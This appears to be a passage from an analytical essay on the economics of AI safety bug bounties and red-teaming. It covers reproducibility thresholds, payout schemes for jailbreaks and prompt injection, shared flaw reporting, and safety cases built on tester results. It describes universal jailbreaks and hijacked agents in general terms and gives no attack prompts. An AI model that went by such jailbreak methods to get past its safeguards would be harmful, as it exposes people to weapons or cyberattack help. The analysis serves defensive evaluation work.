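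However, the developer learns more from an application about a person's past than about their ability. In a hypothetical example, 100 skilled people apply, of whom 40 have a professional record and 60 don't. If the developer accepts 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, it admits 42 people and rejects 58, of whom 54 have no record. Some of those 54 may know methods that the professionals would never try. Rejected applicants can still look for jailbreaks in the public product, then post them online or offer them to a buyer such as 0DIN.

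A qualifying test could reduce this loss. The developer could set its filters to block a harmless topic, such as the rules of an invented board game, and ask applicants to get past them. That would measure skill at defeating the filters without exposing dangerous information. Applicants who passed would still need an identity check before they saw the real questions.

Vetted testers search for flaws on the developer's own servers, so the developer can log every attempt. This largely removes the problem of hidden effort. A developer could therefore offer a weekly fee for a minimum amount of logged work, plus a bonus for results, but neither company's terms include a fee. A tester may also develop a jailbreak on another company's model first, and the developer's logs would not record that work.

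Logging also makes it harder for testers to hide a discovery, if the developer's monitoring detects successful attacks. Anthropic lists testing its monitoring among the aims of its programme.

### Failures that happen only sometimes

OpenAI's public programme accepts reports of prompt injection and the resulting data leaks only if the harmful behaviour occurs at least half the time. A rule like this can reject serious flaws that occur less often.

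In a hypothetical example, a failure occurs in 30% of attempts, and the developer accepts a report only if the failure recurs in at least five of ten runs. The developer would accept a report of this failure only 15% of the time, but an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time.

Running more trials would not help the tester. If the developer required 50 successes in 100 runs, a failure that occurs 30% of the time would almost never pass, because with more runs it is less likely to reach the threshold by chance. A small test can also reject failures that meet the standard. One that occurs half the time has a 38% chance of producing fewer than five successes in ten runs.

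The threshold makes least sense when attackers can reach many people. If 1,000 users' agents read the same malicious text and it works 30% of the time, it hijacks about 300 of them. At 50% it would hijack about 500. The harm rises steadily between those rates, with no natural cutoff.

Developers have a reason to prefer failures they can reproduce, because they need to check whether a repair worked. A failure that occurs in 30% of runs has at least a 95% chance of appearing within nine runs, so nine clean runs after a repair are good evidence that the rate has fallen. If the failure occurs in 1% of runs, the developer would need about 300 clean runs for similar evidence.

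### Paying by success rate and severity

A developer could instead publish an amount for each level of severity and adjust it for how often the failure occurs. The adjustment depends on how the failure causes harm. When each success harms another person, as with hijacked agents, the reward could be the severity amount multiplied by the success rate. When one success is enough to cause the harm, as with instructions for a weapon, the developer could pay the full amount if the failure appears at least once in ten fresh runs. The probability of payment then equals the probability that an attacker with ten attempts would succeed.

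The table shows the expected reward for a failure with a severity amount of $10,000.

| True success rate | Five successes required in ten runs | Amount multiplied by success rate | One success required in ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $16 | $1,000 | $6,513 |
| 30% | $1,503 | $3,000 | $9,718 |
| 50% | $6,230 | $5,000 | $9,990 |
| 90% | $9,999 | $9,000 | $10,000 |

OpenAI already applies multipliers to its rewards for ordinary security flaws. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), an exceptional flaw can earn a base reward of $100,000, with bonuses for clear reports and loyal testers. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives an example in which OpenAI multiplies the base by 1.30 because the feature is new and by 1.15 for the quality of the report. The total of $171,925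 implies a further multiplier of 1.15 for loyalty. The bonus for new features directs testers to code that others have searched less, and the loyalty bonus favours regulars over equally able newcomers.

A payment schedule for safety failures would have to resist gaming by both testers and developers. Testers could run a prompt many times and submit only their best results. If a prompt produces a failure in 30% of runs, a tester who privately runs five batches of ten has a 56% chance of getting at least one batch with five or more failures. The developer should therefore ignore the tester's count and do its own runs. It should use the version of the model that was live when the report arrived, because otherwise it could block the prompt first and then record a failure rate of zero.

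Testers might also submit a weak version of a jailbreak and improve it later. Under the proportional rule, a tester could earn $3,000 for a version that works 30% of the time and then $9,000 for one that works 90% of the time. The developer can prevent this by paying only the $6,000 difference for the improvement.

When one jailbreak answers several questions, a tester may split it into separate reports to earn more. Suppose the developer pays $5,000 for each of five questions and a further $25,000 if one jailbreak answers all of them. A universal jailbreak then earns $50,000, but only $25,000 if the tester splits it into five reports. However, a partial jailbreak that answers three questions earns $15,000, which is just enough to recruit the less skilled testers in the earlier example. An open programme that wants only skilled testers should therefore pay less per question, while a vetted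 programme has more freedom in setting that amount.

Reworded copies of a jailbreak are harder to deal with. The developer could adopt a rule of paying for a similar jailbreak only if it still works after the developer has blocked the first one. The rule needs a deadline for blocking the first jailbreak, or the developer could avoid paying by leaving it unblocked.

Grading errors are most dangerous under the rule that requires only one success. Suppose the grader mistakes 2% of harmless answers for harmful ones. A worthless prompt then has an 18% chance of at least one apparent success in ten runs, so its expected reward is about $1,830. Under the five-in-ten rule, its expected reward is less than a cent. Strict reproducibility rules therefore protect the developer against unreliable grading as well as flukes.

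The developer can get much the same protection by asking a second grader to confirm each apparent success. If the two graders' mistakes are independent, the worthless prompt's expected reward falls to about $40, so a $50 deposit would make submitting it unprofitable. Similar graders may make the same mistakes, though, so the second should preferably be a human expert. At $50 an answer, having an expert grade ten runs of five questions would cost $2,500, so the developer would want to use software to discard obvious refusals first.

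A tester could also write dangerous information into the prompt and get the model to repeat it, so the grader should count only what the model added. Severity will still be partly a matter of opinion, and a developer that grades its own failures saves money by rating them less severe. An outside reviewer with access to the rubric could handle appeals.

### A critique from June 2026

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports these programmes but criticises them as too narrow in scope and ambition. Its description of them mostly matches the official terms but needs some corrections.

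The post treats OpenAI's 50% rule as applying to every submission, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to prompt injection and data leaks. The post also quotes a more general requirement that issues be "consistently reproducible", with an exception for high-impact failures that the tester can show are not flukes. The objection to a high threshold still holds, but the rule is less absolute than the post suggests.

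The writer found that OpenAI's safety programme rewarded six vulnerabilities since July 2025 and paid an average of $250, its minimum, over the previous three months. OpenAI's announcement dates the public programme to March 25, 2026. If outsiders could join only then, the six rewards came from roughly three months of public searching instead of nearly a year. The writer thinks robust systems most likely explain the low numbers, but also considers poor publicity and stingy judging.

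The post lists a $25,000 prize and a programme of about three months for OpenAI's biology bounty, but OpenAI replaced both in July, within weeks of the post. For Google, the post gives the $20,000 maximum without the bonuses. It also describes Anthropic's programme as open only to people with relevant experience. Anthropic's published terms require an application but not experience, although its reviewers may require it.

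The writer's main proposals are to pay for almost any failure that could cause substantial harm, accept failures that are much harder to reproduce, raise the top rewards, publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, and make it easier for testers to join. Publishing examples seems well justified, because testers now have to guess what a developer will pay for. Developers could describe the kind of harm, the success rate and the reward without revealing the prompt.

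Paying for a failure that occurs only once is riskier. A failure with a one-in-1,000 rate has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts, and a tester can automate those attempts. So can an attacker, which means the failure may be real and dangerous, but the developer would need a reliable grader and many runs to confirm it. A limit of ten or 100 fresh runs, depending on severity, would keep the cost of confirmation manageable.

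The post also suggests that developers should study whether their bounties help at all, since they may make a negligible difference. None of the three large developers commits in its terms to publishing such a study.

### Why the programmes stay small and secret

Developers justify their narrow scope mainly by what they can fix. In the programme rules quoted in the post, OpenAI calls disallowed content "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". For failures outside its listed categories, it considers a reward only if there is a direct path to user harm and a specific remedy. This keeps out reports that would take up reviewers' time without leading to a fix. It also means testers aren't paid for reporting the hardest problems, those with no known remedy, which may be the ones a developer most needs to hear about.

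The official terms don't explain how the developers chose their maximum rewards. A maximum limits the cost if jailbreaks are common. At $35,000 each, 20 novel universal jailbreaks would cost Anthropic $700,000. Since a repair may remove only one of many jailbreaks, Anthropic could spend that much and still have an unsafe model.

Before bonuses, OpenAI's security bounty pays up to twice as much as its biology bounty. This may be because jailbreaks are easier to find than exceptional security flaws. The gap may also reflect who bears the harm. In Gal-Or and colleagues' race model, the best bounty rises with the buyer's own loss from an attack. A leak of users' chats would hurt OpenAI directly, whereas most of the harm from a biological weapon would fall on other people. A developer that counts only its own losses will set the biology bounty too low for society, even if the amount is right for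 the firm.

Secrecy can limit misuse and keep the test questions useful. A published jailbreak may work until the developer blocks it, and reworded versions may work afterwards. If the test questions leaked, a developer could no longer be sure that a jailbreak worked on other questions, and the leaked questions might themselves guide someone with bad intentions. In its terms, Anthropic gives only a general reason for the confidentiality agreement, to protect the programme's confidentiality.

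Developers can still publish the number of participants, the hours they spent, the payouts and the range of grades. Anthropic published most of these figures for its early tests without giving attackers much help. Testers need them to judge whether a programme is worth their time or pays fairly.

### One report for several developers

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on others, but bounties reward testers for telling one company. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that many researchers did not know the reporting channels existed or which one to use. The forms had seven to 53 fields and classified flaws in different ways. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The survey also found little evidence that developers share reports with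 competitors.

The proposed remedy, also called FLARE-AI, is a free reporting form that can send one report to many recipients. It starts by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops the normal process and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on reporting flaws of this kind.

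The answers to the other two questions determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can use up to 30. The tester can download the finished report without leaving a copy on the system's servers, or choose which developers, security agencies and public databases receive it. The report follows a standard format so that the recipients' software can sort it automatically.

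Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes of the form with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had found earlier, and revised it based on the results. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also warn that a central channel could attract attackers looking for unrepaired flaws, and that large companies will find it easier than small ones to connect their systems to it.

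The form does not pay testers, and the private bounties conflict with it. Anthropic tells testers in its security programme that they are free to report similar vulnerabilities to other companies, but testers in its jailbreak programme may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without its consent, with no exception for other developers at risk. OpenAI's biology programme requires testers to keep all prompts and findings confidential. A tester who has signed either agreement may therefore know that another developer's model is unsafe and be unable to warn that developer.

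Sharing reports also changes what each developer is willing to pay. In a hypothetical example, a search costs $20,000 and has a one-in-four chance of finding a jailbreak that affects four companies, so the reward must be at least $80,000 for a tester to break even on average. Each company values the finding at $50,000, so none would offer $80,000 alone, although the finding is worth $200,000 to the four together. If they split the reward equally, each would promise $20,000 and gain $30,000 whenever a tester succeeded.

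But each company would do better still if the other three paid for the report and shared it. Sharing reports without sharing their funding could therefore lead developers to cut their own bounties. A joint fund would avoid this if companies had to contribute to receive reports early. For the most dangerous failures, the fund should still warn companies that had not paid, because the people at risk from their models had no say in whether they paid.

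## What an unclaimed reward shows

Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, rejected firms' claims that their encryption was sound because nobody had won a contest to break it. A buyer who cites a reward left unclaimed for a year as evidence that a product is sound is making the same argument. In the mid-1980s, for example, the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to recover the original text. Nobody won, although the cipher was badly flawed and cryptographers broke it repeatedly by other means.

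An unclaimed reward can still be evidence of soundness. The evidence is stronger when testers were more likely to find and report a flaw if there was one.

### Ten testers who find nothing

In a constructed example, a flaw exists with probability 1/2. Ten testers search for it and report nothing. A skilled tester finds an existing flaw with probability 0.6 and an unskilled one with probability 0.2, and the buyer cannot tell which kind any tester is. Let *m* be the probability that all ten would miss an existing flaw. If there is no flaw, silence is certain, so by Bayes' rule the probability that a flaw remains is

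*m*/(1 + *m*).

Suppose each tester is independently skilled or unskilled, with equal odds. Each then misses an existing flaw with probability (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6, so *m* is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. The chance that a flaw remains falls from 50% to 0.6%.

The ten testers may instead share the same unknown level of skill, perhaps because the programme attracted only experts or only beginners. Then *m* is (0.4¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰)/2, or about 0.054, and the chance that a flaw remains is 5.1%. The average tester is as able as before, but there is now an even chance that all ten are unskilled, and ten unskilled testers miss an existing flaw 11% of the time. The buyer would need 20 such testers to bring the chance of a remaining flaw back down to 0.6%.

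Doubt about whether testers searched can be a bigger problem, because inviting more testers may not remove it. If there is a 10% chance that nobody searched, *m* is at least 0.1, and the chance that a flaw remains is at least 9%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) extends this reasoning to AI models, where even an acceptable model may fail occasionally. How much a clean result shows then depends on how often the test finds harm in unsafe models compared with acceptable ones. If it finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single clean result cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, even five clean results cut the odds by a factor of only 7.6.

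Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. Suppose an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts the odds by less than a quarter. Kaur assumes the trials are roughly independent, so testers who share blind spots would provide less evidence than calculated here.

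### When the reward decides who searches

So far, all ten testers have searched regardless of the reward. Suppose instead that a search costs $1,000 and that testers search only if they expect to at least break even. The buyer pays every finder in full, so testers can ignore their rivals. They think there is a 1/2 chance that a flaw exists. A skilled tester therefore has a 0.3 chance of earning the bounty and will search only if it is at least $3,333. An unskilled tester has a 0.1 chance and needs a bounty of at least $10,000. The table shows the chance that a flaw remains if nobody claims the bounty.

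| Bounty | Skill varies independently | All ten share the same level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below $3,333 | 50% | 50% |
| From $3,334 to $9,999 | 2.7% | 33% |
| $10,000 or more | 0.6% | 5.1% |

At the lowest bounties nobody searches, so the buyer learns nothing when the reward goes unclaimed. In the middle row only skilled testers search. If all ten testers have the same skill level, there is an even chance that none of them is skilled and nobody searched.

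Counting participants does not solve this problem. Rethink Priorities estimates that bug bounties attract roughly one participant per $50 of prize money, so a $500 prize might attract ten people. In the example, none of them would do a full search for that amount. Schneier similarly calculated that a $10,000 prize would pay for two weeks of a cryptanalyst's work at $125 an hour. He thought that was too little time even to dig through the code, and the cryptanalyst might not win.

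A large bounty can also go unclaimed because testers have better offers. Suppose the bounty is $10,000, skill varies independently from tester to tester, and every skilled tester who finds the flaw sells it to a broker for more. Only unskilled testers would report it, so the chance that a flaw remains when nobody claims the bounty would be 26% instead of 0.6%, and somebody would probably have already sold any flaw that remained.

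### The price of a flaw as a measure of security

Schechter proposed using rewards to measure how much it costs to break a product, rather than whether it has flaws. A firm would offer a fixed reward for each distinct flaw, repair every flaw reported, and wait for the reports to stop. It could then claim that breaking its product cost at least as much as the reward, because anyone who expected to find a flaw for less would have tried.

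The firm could also buy a flaw in a competitor's product. The price would set an upper limit on the cost of breaking that product, since a criminal could have bought the same flaw at that price. A trusted third party would confirm the purchase without revealing the flaw to the competitor. If the price was lower than the firm's own unclaimed reward, the firm could say its product was more secure, at least until the competitor repaired the flaw.

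Ozment illustrates the idea with a firm whose reward starts at $250 and grows until somebody claims it. He writes that it grows by $1 a day, but his figures use $1 an hour. After 32 days without a report, the reward reaches $1,018, and the firm announces this to the trade press. The firm then buys a flaw in a competitor's product for $100.

By this measure, an unclaimed reward can be informative even when nobody searched for flaws. If skilled testers won't search for $3,000, a criminal with the same costs and beliefs who stood to gain $3,000 wouldn't search either. But many criminals stand to gain far more. Ozment says an unclaimed reward shows only that a product can safely protect information worth no more than the reward, totalled across all customers. With 10,000 customers, $1,018 comes to about ten cents each. He accepts that a widely used product protects much more than this, and sees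 the measure as mainly useful for comparing products.

Even that comparison needs a meaningful price, which is hard to get with so few buyers. Ozment treats the product's maker as practically the only buyer, because only the maker can repair the flaw. In a 2005 conference talk, *Vulnerability markets*, Böhme called the market "neither structured nor liquid". In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) argues that a flaw has no intrinsic price and that its value depends on what a particular buyer can gain from it after costs. Flaws in one of two equally secure products could therefore sell for much more because its users are more valuable targets. If brokers outbid the maker, the more popular product's bounty programme may even receive fewer reports.

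Testers' other motives also distort the price. Some report flaws for free or for recognition, so a buyer may pay far less for a flaw than it cost to find. Others wouldn't enter a contest for any realistic prize. Schechter's example of a reassuring lower bound is the reward of up to $200,000 that the security firm RSA offered for breaking its encryption keys. Schneier also considered RSA's contests fair, but thought they worked because researchers were already interested in the problem. If he is right, confidence in the keys should come mostly from that research and only slightly from the unclaimed money.

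The measure can also be expensive to maintain, because a firm that advertises a $20,000 level of security must pay $20,000 for each new flaw that testers report. Ozment notes that complex products often receive a flurry of reports after release, when customers use them in ways the testers never tried. An unclaimed reward before release is therefore weaker evidence about the product in ordinary use.

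### Better evidence from silence

If testers log their hours, an unclaimed reward gives the buyer some evidence of how long a flaw takes to find. Suppose testers would find a flaw once per 1,000 hours of searching on average. They would then have only a 5% chance of finding nothing in 3,000 hours, so an unclaimed reward after that time is fairly good evidence that a flaw takes more than 1,000 hours to find on average. It is little evidence against a flaw that takes 3,000 hours on average, since testers would miss such a flaw 37% of the time.

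These figures assume that every hour adds a new chance of success. Schneier asked whether ten people who each work 100 hours really provide 1,000 hours of analysis, or whether they all try the same things.

The hours may also be uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which studies an improved version of the filters that Anthropic tests through its bounty, uses development times that testers reported themselves. It counts queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the filters, to leave out people who may have been using the access for something else. This is a reasonable check on effort, but it does not measure skill and could exclude a tester who is good at avoiding refusals.

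Planted flaws can also make a lack of reports easier to interpret. In the example of ten testers who share an unknown level of skill, the buyer could plant a flaw that is as hard to find as a real one and pay everyone who reports it. If none of the ten reports a real flaw but six report the planted one, there is a 98% chance that the testers are skilled, and the chance that a real flaw remains drops from 5.1% to 0.2%. If only two report the planted flaw, the testers are probably unskilled, and the chance that a real flaw remains rises to 9.4%. This works only if testers are as good at finding real flaws as planted ones.

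When testers have found some flaws, the buyer can estimate how many remain from the overlap in what independent teams find. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose two teams each find 20 flaws, and 13 are the same. The second team found 65% of the first team's flaws, so the buyer might assume that it found 65% of all flaws, which implies a total of about 31. The teams have found 27 different flaws, so about four should remain.

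That estimate can be far too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose the product has 100 flaws, and each team finds each of 20 easy flaws with probability 0.8 and each of 80 hard ones with probability 0.05. On average, each team would again find 20 flaws, with 13 in common, but 73 would remain undiscovered. If the teams search different parts of the product, their findings overlap less, which makes the estimate too high. Ordinary bounties also lose much of the data needed for this method, because they usually pay only the first finder.

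A decline in reports doesn't show how many flaws remain, because testers may have left. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. If so, a month or two without reports may only be a gap between discoveries.

Raising the reward in steps helps show whether anyone is responding. Suppose nobody claims $3,000, somebody reports a flaw at $5,000, the buyer repairs it, and nobody claims $10,000. The buyer knows that at least one capable tester was searching, so the later silence is better evidence than silence from the start. Schechter suggested raising the reward mainly to save money, since the tester who can find a flaw most cheaply must claim the reward before it rises enough to attract a rival. But a tester may hold a flaw back until the next increase, so the buyer should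 keep the final reward steady for a long time before relying on the silence.

### Arguments that AI safeguards are sufficient

Evaluators now measure something close to an AI model's cost to break. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading models would help with weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026, a random search with their tools cost about $58 per universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower limit on those models' cost. They warn that this result "does not guarantee security". Their tests also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies.

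The results depended heavily on the choice of tester. Of 1,000 random attempts, 63 (6%) produced a universal jailbreak of Grok and 18 (2%) produced one of Gemini. When experts guided the search, 385 of 500 attempts (77%) succeeded against Grok and 231 (46%) against Gemini. A developer that had seen only a few dozen random attempts on Gemini might have found no jailbreak and thought the model secure.

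Developers can use such results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "red teamed" safety cases for models that have dangerous capabilities. Testers try to get past the safeguards and are given extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in more effort. The paper says that current methods can measure how hard the safeguards are to get past, but that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk.

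*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through that missing step in detail for a hypothetical developer. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to large-scale harm. Testers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each tester gets and how long they take. Testers keep their accounts even when the safeguards would have banned them, but the developer adds the delay a ban would have caused to their recorded time.

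The developer then estimates how many people would attempt the harm, how long they would persist, and how likely they would be to succeed with and without the model. If getting past the safeguards takes more time than the model's answers save, the model is of little use to them. The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below a set threshold, and keeps testing afterwards, possibly with bounty participants.

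This argument can hold even if someone eventually finds a jailbreak. But it requires testers who are well motivated, more competent on average than the people they stand in for, and comparably resourced. An unclaimed bounty can't establish any of these. Clymer and colleagues make the requirement easier to meet by considering only novices with less than $30,000 to spend. A team of testers could meet that standard and still be much weaker than a well-funded group of experts, so the safety case must rule out such groups as a threat by other means.

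The hypothetical developer also watches the black market and buys jailbreaks if their price falls below what a novice might pay. This resembles Schechter's use of prices. An unclaimed reward of $35,000, Anthropic's current maximum, would exceed the novice's whole budget. But the first person to find a jailbreak can sell it cheaply to many novices or post it online for free, so a novice may get one for far less than it would cost to find. The safety case therefore relies on the developer repairing weaknesses quickly as well. It allows one month to bring a rising risk back under control, a figure that Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary. The case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, and depends on experts' estimates of how many people would attempt the harm and how long they would persist.
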